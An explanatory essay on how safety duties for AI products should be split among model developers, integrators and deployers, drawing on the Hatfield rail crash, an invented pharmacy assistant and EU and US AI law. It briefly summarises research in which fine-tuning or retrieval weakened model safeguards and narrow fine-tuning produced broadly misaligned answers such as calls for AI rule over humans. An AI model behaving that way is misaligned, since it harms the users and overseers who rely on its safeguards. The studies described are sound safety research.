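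Kemp was engineering director of the company that designed the locomotive, so he has an obvious reason to look for causes other than the trains. He is open about this. He also admits that British Rail had studied the cracking in the 1970s but never put it in the specifications for its trains, including the one that crashed. This weakens the case against privatisation, because it shows that a single organisation can also overlook an interface hazard. Kemp objects that the split removed the shared experts and the meetings where engineers from both sides might later have caught the problem.

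The investigation board partly agreed. It gave Railtrack and the train operators joint responsibility for research into the cracking and for a review of track and train design. A standing committee later brought together Network Rail, train operators, leasing companies and manufacturers. It supported computer models that predicted where cracks would form, a modified wheel shape and softer suspension parts. Broken rails rose from about 670 in 1994 to 952 in 1999–2000, then fell to 68 in 2021–22. Better grinding, testing and steel also contributed, so the committee's work explains only part of the fall.

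### Sorting the hazards of an AI product

AI hazards divide in much the same way. A developer-side hazard comes from the model and can appear in any product that uses it. In the pharmacy case, the model might confuse two medicines with similar names. A deployer-side hazard comes from something the integrator or the deployer built or decided, such as a tool that looks up the wrong prescription record. An interface hazard arises only when both sides contribute to it.

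A useful test is to imagine replacing either the model or the product built on it. If the software firm moved the assistant to a rival's model and the danger remained, the cause is probably downstream of the model. If the same danger appears in a travel company's chatbot built on the same model, the cause probably lies with the developer. If replacing either side removes the danger, the cause lies in the interface between them. The test fails for weaknesses that all current models share, because they remain after a change of model even though the integrator did not cause them.

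Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, explain why even outside auditors miss interface hazards. Auditors tend to examine either the model alone or the finished product without looking inside it. Those who examine only the model miss the effects of later additions, while those who examine only the product may find a bad result without learning which part, or which combination of parts, caused it.

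Neumann and Singh illustrate this with an imagined support chatbot for a company's staff. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels this a mental health crisis, and the model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file after expressing momentary stress. Neumann and Singh argue from this example rather than from measurements, but several experiments have measured effects of this kind.

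### Experiments on fine-tuning and integration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe an early and much-cited experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, without trying to weaken its safeguards. They gave it 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and the share of replies with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

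Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or disturbing answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave none.

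In another version of the experiment, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as flawed, but the broad change did not appear. An integrator that inspected only the answers in its training data could not have told the harmful set from the harmless one.

Both companies' usual tests could miss this. The developer tests the model before the integrator changes it. The integrator tests whether the changed model does its new job, in this case writing code, and has no particular reason to test it on anything else.

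Retrieval, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question, can also weaken safeguards. Companies often add it to make answers more accurate. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put more than 5,000 harmful questions to 11 models with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the share of unsafe answers from one model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Unsafe answers appeared even when the documents were safe.

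These percentages are a poor guide to how the pharmacy assistant would behave, because most of the questions were ones its customers would never ask and the models are now old. Newer models may resist such changes better, or fail in different ways. But the experiments show that a bare model that does well on safety tests can do worse once an integrator has adapted it. The software firm therefore has to repeat the tests on the finished product and include questions outside the product's purpose.

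### How much developers and agent builders disclose

A downstream company can repeat a developer's tests only if it knows what they were. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models and practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may come from changes in which companies and questions were covered rather than from new secrecy, but developers left a lot undisclosed even in 2024.

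The index's finding about evaluations matters more here than the average. Developers tend to publish results on their models' abilities and risks but say much less about their methods, and outsiders have little part in the testing. The software firm may therefore learn that the model scored well on medical safety but not whether the test included repeat prescriptions. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, that the index scored all came out in the middle. The index suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

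Less safety information is published about products further down the chain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, products that carry out tasks with some independence. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Agents act through tools and permissions as well as words, so testing the model alone leaves out more about them than about other products. Companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and a customer can ask for them, but it cannot complete a hazard list from public documents alone.

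### The hazard table for the pharmacy assistant

The table below applies the four questions to the pharmacy assistant. "Deployer" in the second column covers both the software firm and the pharmacy chain.

| Hazard | Side | Who sees it first | Who can remove it | Who can only reduce it | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model confuses two medicines with similar names | Developer | The developer, if it tests drug names; otherwise a pharmacist or customer | The developer, by further training | The software firm, by matching names to the prescription record | Whoever takes the tablets |
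| The look-up tool returns an out-of-date prescription | Deployer | The software firm, from its logs | The software firm | The chain's pharmacists | Whoever takes the tablets |
| The chain opens the assistant to patients just home from hospital | Deployer | The chain | The chain | The software firm, by making the assistant ask about recent hospital stays | Those patients |
| A customer mentions a dangerous symptom during a renewal, and the assistant places the order without alerting a pharmacist | Interface | Perhaps nobody, because the chain's staff see an order and not the conversation | No company alone | All three | The customer |
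| The software firm fine-tunes the model on old customer chats and weakens its safeguards | Interface | The software firm, if it repeats the safety tests | The software firm, but only by giving up the fine-tuning | The developer, by sharing its tests | Customers |
| A new model version follows the standing instructions differently | Interface | The software firm, if it knows about the change | The developer, by keeping the old version available | The software firm, by testing again | Customers |
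| Somebody uses a relative's account to stockpile sedatives | Interface | The chain, from its order records | The chain, by excluding sedatives from the assistant | The developer and the software firm, with filters | The relative, and whoever takes the tablets |

The dangerous symptom is the hardest row to fill in. The software firm wrote the instruction to pass symptoms to a pharmacist, but how reliably the model follows it depends on the developer's training. A customer may also mention chest pain only briefly while asking about delivery. The message passes through the developer's servers, but nobody there is looking for missed symptoms at this pharmacy. The chain's pharmacists would recognise the danger at once, but they never see the message. The chain could have them read a sample of conversations that ended in an order, which would at least show how often symptoms are missed.

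The pharmacists' final check is weaker than it looks from the table, where it seems to protect against nearly everything. A pharmacist who compares the tablets with the order will catch a dispensing mistake but may not notice that the order was wrong. Kemp makes a similar point about Hatfield, where trains had been designed largely without regard to the cracking and safety came to depend on inspection and maintenance alone.

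### Signs of a bad list

A long, tidy list of hazards can still be useless, often because a hazard has two owners who each rely on the other's filter. Suppose that the developer's list gives "the integrator's controls" as the safeguard against the stockpiling of sedatives, while the software firm's list gives "the model's built-in safeguards". Each entry looks complete by itself, so the fault shows only when somebody compares the two lists. The companies can then switch off one filter in a test copy of the assistant and see what the other one catches. If neither company can produce a test result of its own, the hazard has no real owner.

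It is also suspicious if no row needs more than one company. Each company finds it easiest to list the hazards in its own work, so combining two such lists will leave out the hazards that arise where their work meets. If train designers and track engineers had compiled their lists separately, rolling contact fatigue would have been missing.

Some owners have a duty but not the means to carry it out. Railtrack had a quality manager for the track around Hatfield, so an organisation chart would have shown no gap. A simple check is to ask the named person to describe the last time they found the hazard and what they did about it. Someone who can only say which document covers it probably cannot control it. Naming "both parties" or "the industry" as the owner creates the same problem. The rail at Hatfield was not replaced in time, and in *Remembering Hatfield*, Mark Phillips, who worked for Railtrack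 at the time and later ran the rail industry's safety board, writes that the industry "collectively" failed to act on the warnings it had.

If an overdue item becomes current again and nobody has changed the product, someone has moved its due date. The list should show the original date next to the new one, with the reason for the delay and any temporary protection in place. Under a similar rule on Network Rail's railway, engineers who postpone a track renewal must now review the risk and reduce it in the meantime.

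Finally, the list may leave out the people who bear the harm. The elderly man whose daughter orders his tablets never uses the assistant, so he will not appear in any customer survey or conversation log. If he receives the wrong strength, his doctor may be the first to hear of it, and the doctor has no connection to any of the three companies. A list that names him should also include how the doctor's report would reach the software firm.

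## Choosing which company carries which duty

A hazard list shows which companies could act on each danger, but not which of them should have to. Regulators, or the companies themselves in a contract, have four broad choices. They can put the duties mainly on the developer, put them mainly on the downstream companies, give each side its own duties, or make one company responsible for both the model and the product. The last option would be the AI equivalent of reuniting track and train, which Britain is now attempting.

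### The cheapest cost avoider

A simple way to choose, drawn from the economics of accidents, is to give the duty to whichever company can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Economists and lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.

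Suppose the pharmacy assistant's look-up tool sometimes returns an out-of-date prescription, and these mistakes cause £50,000 of harm a year (all figures here are invented). The software firm could correct the tool for £2,000. The developer could train the model to question old records for £200,000, or the chain could pay pharmacists £80,000 a year to check every order against the original. The software firm should carry the duty, because its repair is by far the cheapest and costs less than the harm.

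The rule fails when safety depends on both companies taking care. In the case of the customer who mentions chest pain while renewing a prescription, suppose missed symptoms cause £100,000 of harm a year. The harm falls to £60,000 if either the developer spends £10,000 on making the model more reliably follow the instruction to alert a pharmacist, or the software firm spends £10,000 on a separate check for symptoms. If both do, it falls to £10,000.

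One precaution therefore brings the total of spending and harm to £70,000, and two bring it to £30,000. A rule that gives the duty to a single company will probably leave the total at £70,000, because the other company doesn't pay for the harm and so has little reason to spend anything. The company with the duty could pay the other to help, but a small software firm that buys access on a large developer's standard terms has little chance of arranging that.

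A regulator also has to know roughly what each precaution costs, and those costs can change with the next model. The rule is still useful where one precaution is enough to prevent an accident, as a speed limit would have been at Hatfield.

### Duties mainly on the downstream firms

The best argument for giving most duties to the companies that deploy models is that harm depends on how a model is used. The software firm and the pharmacy chain know what the assistant is for, and they are the last to work on it before customers use it. The usual objection is that they can't see inside the model or repair it. A less obvious one is that the developer may do less about safety once the law makes somebody else responsible.

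Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine this second objection with a mathematical model. Its two players are a developer and a downstream firm that adapts the developer's AI for a particular trade. They move in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the AI model, the finished product or both.
2. The developer invests in safety, bringing the AI model to level m.
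3. The downstream firm sees m and decides how much to add, bringing the finished product to level s.
4. The product earns revenue, and the two firms share it.

Either firm can walk away, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in step with it. The payoffs are:

developer's profit = δrs − c₀m²

downstream firm's profit = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − m)²

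Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of each firm's safety work. Because this cost rises with the square of the amount of work, each further improvement costs more than the one before.

We can solve such a game by starting with the last move, which is the downstream firm's. With no rule, that firm adds safety until a further improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, which happens at (1 − δ)r/2c₁ however much the developer has done. The developer can foresee this and, by the same reasoning, invests δr/2c₀.

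A minimum safety standard for the finished product can give the developer a reason to do less safety work. The downstream firm then has to make up the difference, and it will as long as it doesn't lose money. The developer gives up some revenue but may save more in costs.

The table below gives a numerical example in arbitrary units, with r, c₀ and c₁ set to 1 and the revenue split equally. The case with no rule and the case with minimums on both firms are worked examples from Laufer and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formulas.

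| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Product must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| AI model must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| AI model must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

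With no rule, the product's safety reaches 0.50. Requiring the downstream firm to meet a minimum of 0.40 can lower it. If the developer stops investing, the downstream firm will still bring the product up to 0.40, because a profit of 0.040 is better than nothing. The developer loses 0.050 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so it gains by stopping. Safety then falls by a fifth, even though the downstream firm obeys the rule and does more work than before.

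With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and one above 0.50 makes it safer, unless it is so high that the firms abandon the product. A strict minimum on the product alone does improve safety, but the downstream firm bears the cost. The developer does just enough to keep that firm from leaving, and takes all the profit.

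The effect remains when the revenue split changes, though it is weaker when the downstream firm keeps more of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues also found it when the firms bargained over the split beforehand and when the firms could invest in performance as well as safety.

Three other assumptions in the game matter more. The first is that the developer's safety work and the downstream firm's are interchangeable, so the downstream firm can replace whatever the developer leaves out. The pharmacy's software firm could do that for some hazards, for example by checking drug names against the prescription record, but it could not repair the weights of a hosted model. The second is that the downstream firm never makes the product less safe, whereas real fine-tuning sometimes does. The third is that customers reward safety enough for both firms to invest in it without a rule. If they didn't, safety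 would start at zero and a rule could not lower it.

The wording of the rule also matters, because a duty to do particular work is safer than a duty to achieve a particular score. Each minimum in the table that applies to the product is a level the product has to reach, so the downstream firm has to do more when the developer does less. If the regulator instead required the downstream firm to add 0.30 of its own, then under the same formulas the developer would still invest 0.25, because cutting back would no longer make the other firm do more, and safety would rise to 0.55.

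These findings come from a theoretical model, and Laufer himself cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that it does not measure the effect of any existing law. Testing each kind of rule on real companies would be prohibitively difficult. A large developer sells to thousands of firms in many trades, so a rule for pharmacies alone would give it little reason to neglect its AI model. The risk of neglect is greater if weak downstream rules cover most of the developer's market.

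Asking which single company is best placed to prevent harm is the right question for the out-of-date prescription, but it leads to the wrong answer for the missed symptom. Laufer therefore goes too far in arguing, in the same article, that debates about this question miss the point.

### Duties mainly on the developer

According to Laufer and colleagues, a rule on the developer alone cannot backfire in this model, because the downstream firm moves last and has nobody to leave the work to. Such a rule also has practical advantages, since developers are few and mostly well funded, and a repair to a hosted model can reach every product that uses it. Downstream firms are far more numerous. Even in 2023, the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000.

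That figure comes from *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), which also explains the main objection. A developer cannot predict everything that other companies will do to its model. If it is held legally responsible anyway, it may forbid useful changes or watch its customers too closely. Most of the controls it could use are impractical once it has released the model's weights.

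By "downstream developers" they mean anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model, so roughly the integrators. Their definition is broad enough to include the pharmacy's software firm, which has connected tools to the model. It leaves out the pharmacy chain, which uses the product as supplied. They compare three options for governments:

- Regulate the downstream firms directly. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification itself, and well-meaning firms would know what to do. But the cost would fall hardest on small firms, and the regulator would have many more companies to supervise.
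- Require developers to guard against dangerous modifications, for example by testing what fine-tuning could do to the model, vetting customers and leaving a safety margin. Many developers already do some of this. But the regulator might have no power over the downstream firm, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to carry out fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent company to do.
- Make no new regulations, and instead clarify tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, or publish voluntary guidance. This is quick and flexible, but firms can ignore guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove which company was careless.

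Williams and colleagues recommend that governments begin with voluntary guidance for both developers and downstream firms. They say regulation of developers, when it comes, should require them to consider how other firms might modify their models. They also recommend that governments investigate harms involving modified models, and regulate a small group of downstream firms if those harms continue.

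Choosing that group is difficult. The preprint of the paper lists four qualities of a good criterion: it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't catch too many firms. No criterion on its list has them all. A threshold for computing power is easy to measure, for instance, but misses cheap fine-tuning that strips out a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues therefore combine several in three questions:

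1. Does regulation already cover the original model?
2. Has the downstream firm intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards?
3. Does the firm have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer?

If the original model is covered and the answer to either of the other questions is yes, a firm would have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has taken adequate precautions.

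This is a sensible way to keep the group small, but it relies heavily on what the firm knows. The experiment by Qi and colleagues showed that an integrator can weaken safeguards by accident, and one that never tests for this might have no reason to suspect it. A firm that checks less is therefore less likely to have duties. Requiring every integrator that fine-tunes a covered model to repeat the developer's safety tests would close most of this gap, at some cost to small firms.

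Williams and colleagues also focus largely on severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most of the pharmacy assistant's everyday mistakes would not meet their test of unacceptable risk, so a government that followed their advice would still need other rules for them.

### Separate duties on both

The strongest argument for placing duties on both companies is that each can do something the other cannot. In the numerical illustration, minimum safety requirements for both companies double the product's safety and raise both companies' profits. Without the requirements, both do too little safety work, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half the revenue it brings in.

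A promise by the downstream firm to do more would not help, because the developer knows in advance that once it has invested, the downstream firm would make more money by breaking the promise. A rule that binds both firms solves the problem, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. An enforceable contract between two companies might also solve it, if each could check the other's work.

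Older industries already divide duties like this. According to the preprint by Williams and colleagues, a company that modifies a certified aircraft in the United States or the EU needs a further certificate covering both the new part and its effect on the original design. American makers of food additives must supply directions for safe use, and food producers must stay within the limits. An AI developer could similarly state which uses and changes it has tested, and leave the integrator to justify anything beyond them.

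The main objection to separate duties is that each company may leave work to the other. The required safety levels can also be set badly. Laufer and colleagues found that safety can still fall when both firms face a minimum, if the product's minimum is weak and the developer's is much lower. Separate duties therefore take more effort to write and check than a duty on one company.

### One firm for the model and the product

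The formulas also give a reason not to split the work between two companies. A single firm that did both jobs would keep all the revenue, so it would invest 0.50 at each stage and reach a safety level of 1.00 without any rule. This assumes that the firm would be as good at pharmacy software as a specialist.

Britain is preparing to make this choice for its railway. Great British Railways, a publicly owned body, is to take over the track from Network Rail and run most passenger trains. It does not yet exist in law, because the government can designate a company as Great British Railways only after the Railways Bill becomes an Act. The Bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when UK Parliament's *Railways Bill* page listed the House of Lords text of 26 October as the current version. Rail Technology Magazine expects the new body about 12 months after the Bill becomes law, so late 2027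 is the earliest likely date.

Safety is not among the government's stated reasons for the Railways Bill. The Department for Transport's *Railways Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) cite unreliable services, dissatisfied customers, poor value for money and different prices for the same journey. They attribute these problems to a fragmented system in which nobody is properly accountable. The duties they list for Great British Railways include promoting passengers' interests, good performance and freight, and using public money efficiently. The Bill covers safety in a separate clause, whose heading names ministers and the regulator.

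The new body is still subject to safety law, since the general law under which a jury convicted Network Rail over Hatfield applies to all employers. The omission is understandable because the accident record since 1994 gave ministers no strong safety argument for reuniting track and trains. The creation of Great British Railways therefore doesn't prove that separation was dangerous.

Even this reunion is incomplete, because freight companies and some passenger operators will still run trains on Great British Railways' track, and Scottish and Welsh ministers can use other public companies for their services. Great British Railways will decide who may use the track while running its own trains on it, and the Bill allows appeals against those decisions.

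Research on cost and coordination doesn't settle the matter either. E.CA Economics' *Vertical integration, competition and efficiency in the rail industry* (2024) reviewed the economic literature and found neither integration nor separation strictly better. Switzerland's integrated railway, Germany's holding company and Sweden's separated system all scored well for efficiency. Integration tended to cost less on crowded networks, where track and trains need constant coordination. Deutsche Bahn, which owns both track and trains, commissioned the review. The general finding nonetheless doesn't favour integration, though the review does argue that integration suits Germany.

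In AI, the single-firm arrangement already exists alongside the others, because developers also sell their own finished products. Such a developer still has an internal boundary between the people who train the model and those who build the product. British Rail was a single organisation, yet it failed to use what it knew about rail cracking in its train specifications.

A single firm would solve only part of the problem for the pharmacy. If the chain bought a complete assistant from the developer, there would be no separate integrator, but the chain would still set the permissions and employ the pharmacists. The developer would also have to learn a lot about dispensing.

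A developer that sells its own pharmacy assistant should also meet the same product duties as any other company selling one. If heavy duties applied only to independent integrators, the rule could be unfair to them, and customers might move to the developer's competing product, which would have fewer checks.

### A rule for choosing

No choice suits every hazard, so it is better to decide hazard by hazard than to pick one arrangement for the whole product. A workable rule has four steps:

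1. Ask whether one company, acting alone, can reduce the danger to an acceptable level.
2. If so, give the duty to the company that can do this most cheaply, and require the others to pass on any warning signs they see.
3. If not, give each company whose care matters some specific work of its own, including the developer, and make one company responsible for testing the finished product.
4. If separate companies cannot coordinate that work well enough, put the model and the product under one firm or give up that use.

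Step 2 settles the case of the out-of-date prescription. The software firm can correct the look-up tool most cheaply, so it should have the duty to make the tool check each record's date and reject old records. The chain's pharmacists should report any old prescriptions that get through. The developer needs no special duty, because it cannot tell which prescription is current. If the logs show that the tool worked properly but the chain had failed to update its records, the chain should own that as a separate hazard.

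The customer who mentions chest pain needs step 3. The developer should test how reliably the model follows an instruction to alert a person, publish the results, and repeat the test for each new version. The software firm should build a separate check for symptoms and test the finished assistant with realistic messages, including some that mention chest pain only in passing. The chain should have pharmacists read a sample of conversations that ended in an order, and it should have the power to switch off automatic ordering.

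Telling the software firm that the assistant must catch 95% of dangerous symptoms, and leaving the rest to the firm, would be simpler but could backfire. If the current assistant already catches 97%, the rule is too weak, because the developer could let the model get a little worse and leave the software firm to make up the difference.

A large developer may refuse to run tests for a single pharmacy product. The software firm would then have to measure how often the model misses symptoms, and repeat the work whenever the version changes. If it cannot, or if the assistant still misses too many symptoms, the chain should not let the assistant place an order until a pharmacist has read the conversation.

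## What the law already requires of developers and deployers

Several laws already assign some safety duties, so companies can no longer divide all of them as they like. These laws sort companies by role, the product's purpose, the computing power used to train the model, or revenue, rather than assigning duties hazard by hazard. A company can fall outside all four categories.

The most detailed law is the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers amended in July 2026. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities needed to support them were late. It did not postpone the duties of model developers, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Guides written before that summer often give the old start date for the high-risk rules, 2 August 2026.

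### Duties that apply now in the EU

Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for all of them: writing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. They must also supply information to the companies that build on their models.

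Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls "models with systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so a product may run on an older model whose developer does not yet have to give anyone documentation.

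Systemic risk means harm on a large scale, so these duties are unlikely to require a developer to test whether its model confuses two medicines with similar names.

Two lighter duties cover AI products generally. Providers and deployers must take steps to support AI literacy among their staff, which is weaker than the original duty to ensure it. Since August 2026, the provider of a system that interacts with people must make sure those people know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. If the pharmacy chain operates in the EU, the software firm has to build that notice into the assistant.

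The newest rule, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make such images.

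The amendment's explanatory text adds that the safeguards should suit how the provider released the system. For example, a provider that keeps control through a web interface may have to follow up reports of misuse. Few other rules in the Act match duties so closely to what each company controls.

### High-risk systems in 2027 and 2028

The Act's heaviest product duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways, one of which is by serving a purpose on the Act's list. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the examples of sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The rules for listed uses start on 2 December 2027.

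A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval under certain EU product safety laws, or is itself such a product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The rules for these systems start on 2 August 2028.

The provider of the high-risk system, usually the integrator, will have most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events and allow human oversight. Before launch, it must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements, and after launch it must keep monitoring the system.

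The deployer's list is shorter but not trivial. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- stop using the system, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that even correct use may be dangerous

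Some deployers must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the Act's text, shows that this duty still applies to public bodies and private firms that provide public services, among others.

Many deployers treat their own duties as the vendor's job, according to an adviser who helps them prepare for the Act, writing in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. This is easy to check by asking a deployer to say who has the authority to stop the system, and then to show last month's logs.

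The pharmacy assistant probably isn't high-risk by either route. Renewing a prescription is not a listed use, and software that looks up a record and places a repeat order is hard to classify as a medical device. If the software firm sold the assistant to assess symptoms, medical-device law would probably apply, and the assistant might become high-risk in August 2028.

The amendment also excludes systems used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The exception for dangerous failures would matter for an assistant that can order the wrong tablets, but the rule applies only to regulated products, so it does not bring the assistant into the high-risk group.

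Oddly, software that sorts job applications will be subject to the full set of duties in 2027, while a product that can order the wrong strength of heart tablet may need little more than a notice saying it is an AI. Pharmacy and data protection laws still apply, but they were not written to divide work between a developer, an integrator and a deployer.

### How a company's legal role can change

A company can become a provider after launch without building anything new. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways in which a deployer, distributor or other company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system:

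1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

Under a separate rule, a manufacturer that sells a regulated product under its own name counts as the provider of any high-risk AI safety component inside it, even if another firm developed the component.

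When one of the three changes happens, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider, and since the amendment it can be fined for refusing. However, it owes no help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is generous, because one sentence in the terms of sale could leave the new provider with all the duties and no right to help under this rule.

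All three changes depend on the system being or becoming high-risk. The pharmacy chain could therefore put its own logo on the assistant without taking on high-risk duties. Opening the assistant to patients just home from hospital would make it more dangerous but probably would not change its legal class. Using it to decide which customers with chest pain need emergency care first probably would change its class, because emergency patient triage is on the list of high-risk uses. The chain would then become the provider, even if it had not changed the software.

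"Substantial modification" is harder to apply. It means, roughly, a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects either the system's compliance or its purpose. Schnurr (2026) works through several invented cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the think tank CERRE. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are CERRE members, supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper.

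In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It later uses the system to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

It is less clear whether smaller changes count. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, or use the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version. Each of these could change who gets an interview, but whether it counts depends largely on what the provider foresaw in the first assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in that assessment, so that fewer changes require a new one.

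### The one-third test for fine-tuning

A different test decides whether fine-tuning turns an integrator into the provider of a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page says that only companies making significant modifications take on a model provider's duties. Under the full guidelines, published in July 2025, a company becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Its duties then cover only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will use them in enforcement.

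A common approximation makes the test easy to try out:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually a little shorter than words. If the developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the training took 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴.

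If the software firm fine-tunes the whole model once on a full year of customer chats, at 20,000 conversations a day and 500 tokens each, it trains on 3.65 billion tokens. This takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3.65 × 10⁹, or about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations. That is roughly one nine-hundredth of the threshold, so the firm would not become a model provider.

Integrators often cannot find out how much computing power the developer used. In that case, the guidelines set a fixed threshold: a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. If the model in this example does not have systemic risk, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²² operations. A year of chats would still fall short by a factor of about 15.

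The test measures how much training a company has done, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is, as the small fine-tuning experiment by Betley and colleagues showed. Standing instructions and tools don't count because they involve no training, yet they determine much of what the pharmacy assistant does. The Commission had a reason to set a high threshold, since a low one could have made thousands of small firms count as model providers. But the high threshold also exempts some small firms that have weakened a model's safeguards.

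### Guidance and standards still missing

The Commission said in December 2025 that it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026 to explain how these duties fit together, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In June, Schnurr described these guidelines and others on substantial modification as still in preparation, and no published version of either had been found by early December. The amended Act requires guidelines on changes of role and on deployers' duties but sets no deadline for them.

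The Commission published 167 pages of draft guidelines in May on which systems are high-risk. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that they deal only with classification and leave the duties of providers and deployers for later.

Technical standards are late too. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. An integrator preparing for December 2027 therefore has to interpret much of the law for itself.

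### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest developers but few other companies in the AI supply chain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

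New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has already opened registration.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Independent audits are a real improvement on letting developers publish their own frameworks and report on themselves. But an audit of the developer will not cover the software firm's fine-tuned copy of the model, or the chain's decision to let it place orders without anyone reading them first.

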